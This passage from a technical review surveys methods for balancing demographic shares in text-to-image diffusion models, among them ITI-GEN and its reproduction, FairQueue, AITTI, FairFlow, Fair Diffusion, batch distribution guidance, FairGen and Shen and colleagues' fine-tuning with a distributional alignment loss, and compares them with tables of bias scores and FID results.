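CLIP usually classified the generated images, which weakens these figures because the tokens had been trained to produce differences that CLIP detects. Zhang and colleagues used other classifiers and human checks where they expected CLIP to make mistakes.

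### What the reproduction found

Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, retrained the tokens and labelled some of the pictures by hand. For the six attributes in the table above, hand labels gave discrepancies of at most 0.0012, which confirms the original result. CLIP's labels were much less reliable. They gave a discrepancy of 0.281 for mustaches, while the hand labels showed an even split. Hand labels did show an imbalance for some other attributes. The discrepancy was 0.201 for big noses, roughly an 80/20 split, and 0.113 for heavy makeup.

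Gallo Fernández and colleagues did not reproduce ITI-GEN's results for several attributes at once. They compared ITI-GEN with written class names and with negative prompts, which list what a picture should not contain. The figures below are KL divergences from equal shares across all attribute combinations.

| Attributes | ITI-GEN, original | ITI-GEN, reproduction | Class names, reproduction | With negative prompts, reproduction |
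|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gender, age and eyeglasses | 0.061 | 0.379 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| Gender, age, eyeglasses and smiling | 0.094 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |

CLIP assigned the classes in the reproduction, so labelling errors may explain part of the gap. They don't explain all of it, because in the pictures with four attributes, people meant to be old looked almost the same as people meant to be young, and many who should have had glasses did not.

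Training time also grew exponentially with the number of attributes. Going from one binary attribute to six multiplies the number of combinations by 32 and the number of reference photos by six, so training takes almost 200 times as much work. Training a single attribute took about a minute on the hardware used, so six are feasible, but many more would be difficult.

Negative prompts change one part of classifier-free guidance. If "eyeglasses" replaces the empty prompt, the sampler moves the picture away from eyeglasses:

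ε̃ = ε(z, n) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, n))

Here c is the ordinary prompt, n is the negative prompt, and s is the guidance scale, which Gallo Fernández and colleagues set to 7.5. Negative prompting requires no training. It came closer to equal shares than ITI-GEN for 31 of the 40 attributes, as labeled by CLIP, did worse for seven and tied for two. It failed for "no beard", where every picture fell into the same class.

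Results on image quality were mixed. ITI-GEN had a better FID (54.9) than written prompts with negative prompts (65.1), but people who compared images side by side preferred those from the written prompts in 57% of cases. This is possibly because the photos used to compute FID resemble the CelebA photos used to train the tokens, which would favour ITI-GEN.

Tokens trained with "a headshot of a person" also worked for "a headshot of a doctor" and "a headshot of a firefighter", but the pictures were worse, with FIDs above 150. Retraining for each occupation would avoid this, but ITI-GEN would lose one of its main conveniences.

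### When a token learns the wrong difference

All the pictures ITI-GEN made with its "bald" tokens showed men, and all those made with its "not bald" tokens showed women. Most of the bald people in the reference photos were men, so the two groups of photos differed in gender as well as baldness. When Gallo Fernández and colleagues combined the baldness tokens with gender tokens, ITI-GEN still produced no bald women.

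Zhang and colleagues had noticed a similar failure with men wearing heavy makeup. They attributed it to the image model, which can hardly produce such a rare combination. That can't fully explain the failure with bald women, because the same image model produced them when Gallo Fernández and colleagues used negative prompts.

One experiment tested how the choice of reference photos affects the tokens learned for eyeglasses, an attribute that normally combines well with gender. In one set of photos, everyone with glasses was a man and everyone without glasses was a woman. The tokens failed to learn glasses, and requests for women with glasses produced men. When everyone in the set was a man, the tokens learned glasses correctly. A narrow set of photos is therefore safer than a varied one in which a second attribute changes together with the first.

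As with gender and age, checking each attribute separately would miss such a link. Clothing, hair colour and skin tone can also change with the intended attribute.

On this evidence, written prompts with negative prompts are the better choice for attributes that have clear names. Learned tokens remain useful for shades and degrees that are hard to name. Gallo Fernández and colleagues used learned tokens for age and skin tone together with written prompts for glasses, which brought the discrepancy close to zero.

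### Repairing distorted pictures

In *FairQueue*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that some ITI-GEN pictures contained dogs, several broken faces or vague cartoons. To see how good prompts should behave, they first studied smiling and high cheekbones, which Stable Diffusion produces correctly from written prompts about 98% of the time. In CLIP, the direction of the difference between the two groups of photos was clearly different from that between the two written prompts. The learned tokens followed the photos almost perfectly, so they also picked up irrelevant differences such as pose and accessories.

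Teo and colleagues then looked at cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token affects each part of the picture. In the early steps, the learned tokens affected scattered or irrelevant areas, and words such as "of" and "a" became unusually active.

To find out when the damage occurs, they switched prompts partway through generation. Starting with the learned tokens and finishing with a written prompt gave distorted pictures, while the reverse order gave good ones. The tokens therefore distort the picture while the overall layout is forming, but work well once a proper face is in place.

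FairQueue uses this result. It runs the first steps with the original prompt, then switches to the learned tokens and strengthens their attention to compensate for their absence from the earlier steps. In tests on smiling, switching after 20% of the steps worked best. Later switches left too few steps to change the expression.

The method made the images match the prompt better for every attribute in the comparison and kept them closer to what the original prompt would have produced. Its effect on the shares was less consistent. The distance from equal shares fell from 0.318 to 0.005 for high cheekbones, stayed at 0.006 for gender, and rose from 0.014 to 0.025 for eyeglasses. For gender, age and eyeglasses together, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.208, so the shares of the combinations were still uneven.

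### A token that leaves the class open

ITI-GEN chooses a class for each picture before generating it. In *AITTI*, Hou, Li and Loy (2024) wanted a single token that makes the model itself produce an even mixture of classes. Like the prompt tokens that Shen and colleagues trained by fine-tuning, this token does not specify a class at generation time.

A fixed token did not work well. Hou and colleagues trained one for gender, and it reduced the KL divergence from 0.440 to 0.272 for occupations that the model usually shows as female, but only from 0.517 to 0.415 for those it usually shows as male. The token seemed to have learned to add men. AITTI therefore uses a small network to adjust the token to the occupation in the prompt, so that "doctor" and "nurse" can get different corrections.

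Training still requires class labels. Hou and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each class in each of 24 occupations. For a picture of a female firefighter, their "anchor loss" penalises the squared difference between the network's noise predictions under two prompts, one with the inclusive token and one with the word "female" (or "male" if the firefighter is male).

The token cannot match both words, so the smallest average error comes from a weighted average of the two predictions, with weights that depend on how likely each class is given the noisy picture. If the predictions for each class are accurate, this weighted average also generates an even mixture, so the loss has the right optimum. Training on 70% men would move the optimum to 70/30, but each new target would need new training, whereas ITI-GEN only changes how often it uses each token set. Hou and colleagues aimed only for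 equal shares.

In practice, AITTI falls well short of that optimum. The table shows average KL divergences from equal shares over 24 occupations not used in training.

| | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.358 | 0.597 | 0.232 |
| AITTI | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.217 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.008 | 0.370 | 0.156 |

A gender score of 0.130 is equivalent to a 75/25 split. The comparison for race is unfair to ITI-GEN, because Hou and colleagues used its skin-tone tokens and then sorted the pictures by race. When AITTI's gender, race and age tokens were combined in one prompt, the race score went back up to 0.593, almost the same as without any token. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender token reduced the discrepancy only from 0.417 to 0.307.

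Leaving the class open makes sense for someone who doesn't want to assign a gender to each picture, but with a definite target, choosing the class first is more accurate and makes the target easier to change.

### Successors for newer models

Recent methods still use a learned correction but change where it comes from or where it acts. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) uses no reference photos or prior training. A procedure assigns each picture a class from the target distribution. During generation, the method repeatedly estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to check how well it fits the class, and adjusts the prompt's embedding. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this lowered a measure of gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 across six professions. The adjustment is tailored to each picture, but every picture needs extra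 computation, and the class again has to be described in words.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt's embedding stays fixed while the picture forms, but in newer models such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, text and picture pass through the same layers and influence each other. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal representation of neutral prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that it quickly moved towards the stereotyped class. They conclude that the developing picture feeds the stereotype back into the text, so correcting the prompt alone may miss part of the bias.

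They make the same objection to *FairImagen* (2025), which removes demographic information from the prompt's embedding before generation. In their view, forcing the embedding to be neutral can also produce people with ambiguous features or reduce image quality.

FairFlow places its learned vectors inside the image model. To choose the layers, Chen and colleagues generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, using the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair. They then copied one layer's output from the second run into the first and measured how much closer the first picture came to the second. A few layers had most of the effect, including layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev.

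For each class, training then finds one vector per selected layer that makes the first prompt behave like the second. A penalty keeps the vectors small. Without it, they also encode differences in background and lighting, much as ITI-GEN's tokens encode pose and accessories. FairFlow adds the vectors only early in generation, and an operator sets the shares by choosing how often to apply each class's vectors.

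Chen and colleagues report that FairFlow produces more even shares across gender, race and the two combined than the unmodified models and the earlier methods they tested. But FairFlow learns from pairs of written prompts, so each class needs a name from which the model can generate the right images. It therefore does not replace reference photos for attributes such as small differences in skin tone.

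## Guidance while the images are being generated

FairFlow and FairQueue already act partway through generation, but both use vectors trained for each class. Guidance methods correct the image at many denoising steps without changing the prompt or the model's parameters. They need access to those steps, which customers of hosted models usually don't have.

Guidance can apply a target in two ways. The program can sample a class for each image from the target distribution and steer the image towards that class, or it can set only the class totals for a batch, without specifying which images should change.

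### Drawing a class for each image

*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fair Diffusion, which uses a lookup table. Each entry pairs a concept, such as "firefighter", with instructions for steering the image. When a prompt contains the concept, the program picks a steering direction at random. With a 50% target, about half of the images move towards "female person" and away from "male person", and the rest move the opposite way. For a 70/30 target, the program picks the two directions with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If no entry matches the prompt, the program generates the image as usual, so whoever fills in the table also decides which prompts are open to steering.

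The push is an extra term in the noise prediction:

ε̄ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z)) + γ(z, e)

Everything before γ is classifier-free guidance with strength s. The new term γ pulls the noisy latent z towards one of the phrases in e and away from the other. Friedrich and colleagues took this term from semantic guidance, an existing image-editing technique.

Guidance changes the rest of the picture less than adding "female" to the prompt does. In one example, adding the word produced a completely different picture of a firefighter, while guidance from the same starting noise changed the person's apparent gender and kept the composition. The results depend on the choice of phrases. Steering towards "female person" worked less well without also steering away from "male person", and Stable Diffusion handled words such as "non-binary" poorly.

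### The audit of 1.8 million training images

Friedrich and colleagues also asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 copies the gender shares of its training data. They searched LAION-5B, the web collection that supplied the training images, for faces of people in about 150 occupations and ran a gender classifier on the 1.83 million images they found. They then generated 250 pictures for each occupation and compared their gender shares with those in LAION-5B.

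For 56% of the occupations, the generated pictures were further from an even split than the training images. For 22% they were closer to it, and for the remaining 22% the two shares differed by at most four percentage points. Balancing the training data might therefore not be enough to balance the output. CLIP selected the training images, which weakens the comparison because CLIP itself associates men more closely with science and engineering.

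In Fair Diffusion, Friedrich and colleagues grouped occupations by whether their training images showed mostly women or mostly men. With guidance, the median share of women in each group was within four points of 50%, although some individual occupations stayed outside that range. The groups had to be reported separately because the average over all occupations was near 50% even without guidance. "Dishwasher" failed because the model mostly drew the machine.

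Fair Diffusion applies its push regardless of what the image would otherwise have shown. A firefighter who is already clearly becoming a man is as likely to be pushed towards "female person" as one whose face could still become a man's or a woman's.

### Prescribing only the total

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, call the approach with a preset class for each picture sample guidance. Their alternative, distribution guidance, works on a whole batch:

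1. Denoise N pictures side by side.
2. At each step, take the features from the narrowest layer of the denoising network and let a small classifier estimate each picture's class probabilities.
3. Average these probabilities over the batch to get the estimated shares p̂.
4. Change the features slightly so that p̂ moves towards the target q, then continue denoising.

The change to the features h of each picture is

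h̃ = h − η · ∇D(p̂, q)

where D is the chi-square distance between the two distributions, ∇D is its gradient with respect to h, and η sets the strength. Using internal features keeps the method cheap. A linear classifier was enough, and training it on 2,000 labelled faces took about eight minutes. Guidance through an ordinary image classifier took seven times as long and worked poorly in the early steps, when the program can only guess what the finished picture will look like.

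### Why borderline images change first

Parihar and colleagues tested how hard it is to change a picture's class. They took faces that a model was going to generate as women, sorted them into four equal groups by distance from a gender classifier's decision boundary, and guided all of them towards "male". The two groups nearest the boundary became convincing male faces, while the other two came out distorted and had a worse FID against real photos of men. This is probably because the classifier only becomes reliable in the later steps, and by then a face with strongly female features has largely formed.

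Sample guidance picks its pictures from all four groups equally. Distribution guidance mostly changes the two nearest groups, and this follows from the gradient. Let p_i be the probability that picture i shows a woman. With two classes and a linear classifier, the update changes the classifier's score for picture i in proportion to

(q − p̂) · p_i(1 − p_i)

The first factor is the same for the whole batch. The second is 0.25 for a picture on the boundary and about 0.02 for one with p_i = 0.02, so the borderline picture gets a push nearly 13 times as strong.

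In a batch of eight doctors with a target of 50% women, the probabilities that each image shows a woman must add up to four, but at some step they add up to only 2.22. The last column shows the result of repeating small updates until the total reaches four, ignoring any changes from denoising.

| Picture | Probability of a woman | Relative push, p(1 − p) | After batch guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
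| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Total | 2.22 | | 4.00 |

Pictures 2, 3 and 4 become women, and the four clear men stay men.

Sample guidance would instead choose four of the eight pictures at random to show women. Picture 1 and pictures 5 to 8 are far from the boundary, and each has a 50% chance of being assigned the class it doesn't fit. On average, 2.5 pictures would need a difficult conversion, and only one of the 70 possible choices avoids such conversions.

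The random choice causes the difficult conversions. Assigning "woman" to the four pictures with the highest probabilities would avoid them too, but it would also require access to the whole batch.

### How large the advantage is

Parihar and colleagues measured the fairness discrepancy, which is the straight-line distance between the average class probabilities and the target. With two classes, dividing this distance by √2 gives the difference between each class's share and its target. The table reports that difference in percentage points, with a target of 50%. The face model was trained on celebrity photos and takes no prompt.

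| Model and attribute | Unmodified | Sample guidance | Batch guidance | FID, sample guidance | FID, batch guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face model, gender | 12.6 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Face model, eyeglasses | 17.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Face model, race (two classes) | 23.6 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 56.5 | 52.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender of a person | 22.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
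| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender of a doctor | 25.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 68.4 | 67.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender of a firefighter | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 69.4 |

Batch guidance was clearly better on the face model. On Stable Diffusion, which takes prompts, unlike the face model, the two methods nearly tied in shares and image quality. These figures therefore give little support to the argument about distorted pictures for text-conditioned models, though it may well be right for them too.

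The same test included two methods from other groups, and no method was best for every prompt. Fair Diffusion missed the target by 2.5 points for doctors and firefighters, but by 16.1 points for a person without an occupation. ITI-GEN missed by 3.5 points for a person, 5.1 for doctors and 13.0 for firefighters.

Other targets were harder to reach. When Parihar and colleagues set a target of 80% men for the face model, the result was about 12 points off. For equal shares of all eight combinations of gender, race and eyeglasses, the fairness discrepancy fell only from 0.768 to 0.408. The method depends on a classifier that fits the model. One trained on celebrity photos had no effect on Stable Diffusion, so they trained another on 10,000 of Stable Diffusion's own pictures. They also used a background classifier to balance land and water behind a duck, so the method isn't limited to people.

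### What a batch costs

In a guided batch, whether one picture shows a woman depends on the other pictures. If a user regenerates picture 3 from the table without the rest of the batch, using the same starting noise, the doctor may turn out to be a man. Audits of face-recognition software need independent draws, so batches that always contain four women and four men also cause the sampling problem described earlier for those audits.

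Guidance works less well with small batches. On the face model, the gender share missed its target by 7.6 points in batches of two images, 5.2 in batches of eight and 3.3 in batches of a hundred. Image quality was also worst in batches of two.

Applying the method to a single picture would do harm, because with N = 1 the estimated share of women is just the probability that the picture shows a woman. A 50% target then pushes this probability towards 0.5, which produces a person whose gender the classifier cannot determine. Larger batches have a weaker form of this problem, since eight doctors with a probability of 0.5 each also give an estimate of four women. If all eight are clearly men, none is borderline, and the gradient does not favour changing any one over the others. The Stable Diffusion tests did not cover such a case, since even the doctors started at roughly 75/25.

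### Guidance for one image at a time

One way to do without a batch is to derive each picture's push from the source distribution. Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, give every picture x the weight

w(x) = Σ P(i | x) · q_i / p_i

where P(i | x) is the probability that x belongs to class i. Their face model produced 29.6% men. With a 50/50 target, a clear man gets a weight of 0.50/0.296, or 1.69, a clear woman gets 0.71, and a face halfway between gets 1.20. Guidance moves each picture towards a higher weight. Clear cases hardly move, for the same reason as in batch guidance. In theory, the method also preserves the variety within each class.

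Guidance at the theoretical strength produced 41.1% men. Doubling the strength raised the share to 52.2%, with an FID of 21.6, and tripling it raised the share to 61.5%, so the strength needs tuning. Drawing a class for each face produced 51.0% men, but with a worse FID of 24.3. The test used a single model without prompts. A text-conditioned model has a different source distribution for every prompt, so the operator would have to estimate many distributions.

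Another option is to keep a record of earlier pictures, as DebiasPI does with its counts. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this to avoid the chance variation of independent draws. It groups past prompts by similarity and records the share of each class in each group. If the pictures of programmers so far show mostly men, FairGen guides the next one towards a woman.

The guidance itself also adapts to the prompt. Fair Diffusion uses the same two phrases for every prompt, whereas FairGen has a language model rewrite the whole prompt once for each class, for example as "A female computer programmer works hard in office". The noise prediction is then

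g · ε(z, c) + (1 − g) · I · (ε(z, c₁) − ε(z, c₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the rewritten prompts, g is a weight between 0 and 1, and the record determines whether I is +1 or −1. FairGen applies this guidance only in the middle quarter of the denoising steps. Kang and colleagues found that later steps undid much of the effect when they applied it earlier, and that the images matched their prompts less well when they applied it later.

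Kang and colleagues tested FairGen on Stable Diffusion 2 with prompts that describe whole scenes, such as a construction worker laying bricks. FairGen reduced their gender bias score by 68.5%, compared with 2.7% for Fair Diffusion. On simpler prompts about occupations, the reductions were 80% and 34.5%. Many of the scores are above 0.5, which is impossible for a distance from a 50% target, so only the comparison between methods is informative.

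The comparison also favours a method with a memory, because Kang and colleagues generated only ten pictures per prompt. At that number, a perfect method with independent draws would still miss 50% by about 12 points on average, while a perfect method with a memory could produce five of each every time. The gap between FairGen and Fair Diffusion is too large for this advantage alone to explain. Control over several attributes was much weaker, with a reduction of only 15% for gender, race and age together.

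Generation took 21% longer than with the unmodified model. Kang and colleagues don't report a training time for FairGen, although they had to train the language model that rewrites the prompts.

The record stores numerical versions of users' prompts, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy risk. It is also empty for the first picture, so they suggest a coin toss. If many users share one record, the person shown in one user's picture depends on other users' earlier prompts. Like any pooled count, the record could also hide a stereotype if "doctor" and "nurse" ended up in the same group.

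*MMD Guidance* (2026) also uses earlier pictures, but its target is a set of reference images instead of a list of shares. It pulls each new picture towards the reference set and pushes it away from the pictures already generated. This suits a user who has examples of the desired mixture but no categories for it.

### Adjusting the whole denoising process

In May 2026, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, returned to batches with a more thorough method. Ordinary guidance makes a decision at each step from a half-finished picture. Luan and colleagues generate the whole batch, measure the shares in the finished pictures, and trace the error back through every step. They then adjust a small nudge u_t at each step t and generate the batch again, usually for about ten rounds. The nudges minimise

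KL(p̂ ‖ q) + (ρ/2) · Σ ‖u_t‖²

The first term is the distance from the target, and the second penalises large nudges, which keeps the images close to what the model would normally produce.

This method was compared with a simpler form of batch guidance on a face model, using four racial groups, three age groups and two genders. The figures are total variation distances, so 0.56 means 56% of the pictures would have to change class to match the target.

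| Target | Unmodified | Simple batch guidance | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of race | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| Equal shares of age | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Equal shares of all 24 combinations | 0.566 | 0.444 | 0.112 |
| Uneven shares of the 24 combinations | 0.493 | 0.531 | 0.142 |

For uneven shares of the 24 combinations, simple batch guidance was worse than no guidance. It also damaged the pictures. When the target was equal shares of race, its FID was 104, compared with 51 for the unmodified model and 46 for the new method. The simple version used guesses about the finished picture rather than internal features, so these results don't show that the method of Parihar and colleagues would fail in the same way.

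All the models in these experiments were unconditional, so they took no prompt. Luan and colleagues leave conditional models to future work. Their results show how well a batch of generated faces can match a target, but not whether images generated from a prompt for doctors would still look like doctors.

Ten rounds of the method also take roughly 30 to 40 times as much computation as normal generation, because tracing the error back takes two to three times as much as generating the batch. The batch has to be large enough to estimate the shares. Luan and colleagues used 20 to 24 faces for a single attribute and 72 for the 24 combinations. In their tests on small pictures of objects, the best batch size for equal shares was about five times the number of classes. By that rule, the 16 combinations of gender, age and race in Jiang and colleagues' headshots would need about 80 pictures at once.

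## Fine-tuning an image model towards chosen shares

Guidance repeats its corrections every time someone generates a picture. Fine-tuning changes some of the model's parameters once, so that an ordinary run with an ordinary prompt produces the target shares without a batch, a classifier or extra denoising steps. However, tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which, as Jiang and colleagues point out, is far more access than sampling from a hosted model requires.

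Researchers still compare new methods with the one Shen and colleagues published in 2023. It fine-tunes the model on pictures the model has just generated, reducing a loss that measures how far those pictures are from what the operator wants. This is hard because the loss has to represent the desired mixture across a set of pictures, which scoring each picture separately cannot do, and because training has to backpropagate the loss through about twenty denoising steps.

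### How the loss gives each picture a class

The distributional alignment loss assigns a class to every picture in a batch, and the assignment depends on the rest of the batch. One training step works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of N pictures for one prompt and let a classifier estimate each picture's class probabilities.
2. Draw N labels at random from the target distribution q.
3. Hand out the labels so that the pictures would have to change as little as possible in total.
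4. Average over all possible draws, which gives the probability that each picture receives each class.
5. Label each picture with its most probable class, but ignore pictures for which that probability is below a threshold C.

In step 3, an image's distance from a label is how far the classifier's probabilities for that image are from complete certainty in that class. Finding the assignment with the smallest total distance is a small case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

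Suppose a batch has four pictures of doctors, the classifier labels all of them male, and the target is 50/50. Randomly drawing a target label for each picture gives 16 equally likely combinations. If a draw contains one "female" label, it goes to the picture with the highest probability of "female", because this keeps the target labels closest to the classifier's probabilities. A second "female" label goes to the picture with the next-highest probability, and so on.

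| Picture | Classifier's probability of "female" | Gets "female" if the draw contains | Probability of "female" label | Push at C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | at least one | 15/16 | Towards female |
| B | 0.20 | at least two | 11/16 | None |
| C | 0.10 | at least three | 5/16 | None |
| D | 0.05 | four | 1/16 | Towards male |

The probabilities of a "female" label add up to two women, as the target requires, but only A and D pass the threshold. The loss is then

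L_align = −(1/N) · Σ log h_i(y_i)

where y_i is the class assigned to picture i, h_i(y_i) is the classifier's probability for that class, and the sum covers only the pictures above the threshold. Picture A contributes 1.20 to the sum and picture D only 0.05, so almost all the pressure falls on A.

For gender, Shen and colleagues used batches of 24 pictures and a threshold of 0.8. The ten pictures that look most female are labelled "female", the ten that look most male are labelled "male", and the loss does not push the four in between towards either class. This allows for chance variation. A model that drew men and women with equal probability would produce a 12/12 split in only 16% of batches, but it would produce between 10 and 14 women in 69% of them, and in those batches the loss does not push any picture to change class. A fixed list of 12 "female" and 12 "male" labels would push pictures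 to change class in every batch that was not split 12/12, even though the model was already balanced. Shen and colleagues rejected such a list as too strict for a small sample.

When a target is too small for the batch size, no picture can reach the threshold for that class, so the loss never pushes any picture towards it. For example, with a target of 5% and a batch of 24, the chance of drawing at least one label of the rare class is 71%, which is below a threshold of 0.8. An operator with this target would need a lower threshold or batches of at least 32.

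Like batch guidance, the loss mostly selects pictures that are easy to change, but it needs the batch only during training. The finished model generates each picture independently, so someone who asks for a picture of a single doctor gets a random draw from the learned mixture.

### Keeping the rest of the picture

The alignment loss alone would let training change anything that affects the classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and use it to generate a second picture from the same prompt and starting noise. An image loss penalises differences between the two pictures, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, a model trained on images without captions.

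The weight of this penalty depends on whether the picture needs to change. In the gender experiment, the weight is 8 if the original picture already shows the assigned class. If it shows the other class, the weight falls to 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. A picture of a man that should still show a man therefore has to stay much the same, while one that should show a woman instead can get a new face but should keep roughly the same background.

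A further loss keeps faces realistic by penalising the distance between each generated face and the most similar face in a collection of real photographs. The classifier receives only the face, cropped by a face detector, so training cannot meet the target by changing the background. However, this defines gender and race by facial features alone, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge may marginalise people whose faces are atypical for their group.

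### Why the exact gradient explodes

To lower a loss, training needs its gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The difficulty is that the same network runs at every denoising step. A small change in its parameters alters the noise prediction at one step, which alters the noisy picture that the next step receives, and so on to the end. For the finished latent z_0 and the parameters θ, the gradient has the form

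dz_0/dθ = − Σ A_t · B_t · ∂ε_t/∂θ

Here ε_t is the noise prediction at step t, and ∂ε_t/∂θ is the direct effect of the parameters on it. A_t is the weight of that prediction in the finished picture, and B_t contains all the prediction's effects on later predictions.

B_t grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. With a hypothetical growth of 20% per step, a change made 19 steps before the end would be about 32 times as large by the end. The noisiest steps therefore dominate the sum. Their contributions also vary greatly between runs, because each is the product of the effects of many steps.

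Shen and colleagues tested the exact gradient on a simple task, adjusting a prompt until the model reproduced a fixed image. After 1,000 iterations the loss had not fallen. Their adjusted gradient drops the knock-on effects and gives every step the same weight:

(dz_0/dθ)_adjusted = − Σ ∂ε_t/∂θ

This treats the noisy picture at each step as given, although earlier predictions produced it. Dropping B_t was enough to make the loss fall, and equal weights made training steadier.

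The adjusted gradient is no longer the true gradient of the loss. A change that helps at each step separately could still do harm through effects the formula leaves out. Shen and colleagues justify the adjustment by experiment, without proving that it always gives a direction that lowers the loss. Their procedure, adjusted direct fine-tuning, works with any loss that has a gradient with respect to the image, so its use isn't limited to shares.

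Fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation. The gender experiment ran for 10,000 iterations of 24 pictures each, or 240,000 pictures in total, and took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. To fit the calculation into memory, Shen and colleagues stored numbers at lower precision and recomputed intermediate results instead of keeping them. They also varied the number of denoising steps between 19 and 23 so that the model would not adapt to a single number of steps.

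### Results on occupations

In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues tuned the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They trained on 1,000 occupations in the template "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person" and tested on 50 others, using separate classifiers trained for the test.

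Their bias score is the difference between the shares of two classes, averaged over all pairs of classes. For gender, a score of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84/16. The first row of the table gives the score of a model that always produces the same class.

| Model | Gender | Race (four classes) | Gender and race combined (eight classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
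| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Tuning for gender left the racial mixture as uneven as before, and tuning for race made the gender gap slightly larger. An operator therefore has to name every attribute that matters. Tuning for both gave better scores on each attribute than tuning for that attribute alone, but the joint run for gender also used a different face dataset, larger batches, a lower threshold and more iterations, so the combination may not be the cause of the improvement.

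A gender score of 0.16 corresponds to an average split of 58/42. Part of that gap is chance, because even a perfectly balanced model would not score zero on a limited number of pictures. The best of the four earlier methods scored 0.47 for gender. It kept the pictures closer to the originals, but Shen and colleagues argue that some visible change is unavoidable when increasing the share of women. Agreement with the prompt stayed the same as in the original model.

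The effect also appeared in pictures of several people, although training had used only prompts for one person. With two people per picture and all faces counted, the gender score fell from 0.43 to 0.18.

Results were weaker for prompts outside the template. Shen and colleagues tested 40 captions from a web dataset, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Tuning for both attributes reduced the gender score from 0.60 to 0.32, but the race score only from 0.39 to 0.30. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", the gender score fell only from 0.76 to 0.59, still roughly an 80/20 split. Testing only on the template would have greatly overstated the method's reliability for real users' prompts.

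The obvious remedy is to train on more varied prompts. When Shen and colleagues added sports, personal descriptions and captions with a style or setting to the training prompts, the scores fell in all four groups of prompts. The gender score was 0.18 for personal descriptions, 0.37 for sports, and 0.23 instead of 0.16 for occupations. This model also seemed more likely to produce faces that blend male and female features.

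Tuning can also affect prompts that nobody meant to change. The lead author compared pictures for 19 prompts written by real users and found some rougher faces, noisier cartoons and a less recognisable Snoop Dogg. The prompt "A beautiful painting of woman" still produced only women, but more of them were Asian, without a similar rise in Black or Indian women. These are one person's impressions of six pictures per prompt.

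A tuned model has no lookup table that limits the change to certain prompts, so a mixture learned for doctors could spread to prompts where the attribute is a matter of historical fact. With a LoRA adapter, the operator can reduce this risk by switching the adapter off for any prompt that fails the scope test.

### The 75/25 age target

Shen and colleagues also set a target of 75% young and 25% old people, with the boundary at about 40 years, while keeping equal shares for each gender and race. On average, 24.8% of the people in the tuned model's images were old.

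The average is the less impressive part of this result because the original model already averaged 20.2%. It did so by showing people in some occupations as almost all young and in others as almost all old, with senators always old. The standard deviation between occupations fell from 26 percentage points to 9 after tuning. Chance alone would give 3 to 6 points with the 60 to 160 pictures per prompt that Shen and colleagues tested, so some real differences between occupations remained.

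With separate targets, the model could have made the white women young and the Black men old, for example. Shen and colleagues therefore aligned age conditionally on gender and race, aiming for 25% of the people within each combination to be old.

This conditional target leaves few pictures for each combination in a batch. If 40 pictures divide evenly among eight combinations, each has five, and the probability that five draws include at least one "old" label is 0.76. That is above this experiment's threshold of 0.7, but a threshold of 0.8 would have prevented any push towards "old".

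### When tuning misleads the classifier

Shen and colleagues tuned different parts of the model for gender and compared the results. The smallest part was a prefix of five soft tokens, learned vectors placed before the prompt. The largest single part was the U-Net, the denoising network.

| Tuned part | Gender score | CLIP similarity to original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 |
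| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Five tokens worked almost as well as the whole text encoder, although they changed the pictures more. They also seem to have worked much better than the fixed token that Hou and colleagues trained for gender. But the two experiments used different losses and scores, and Hou and colleagues trained on only 24 occupations.

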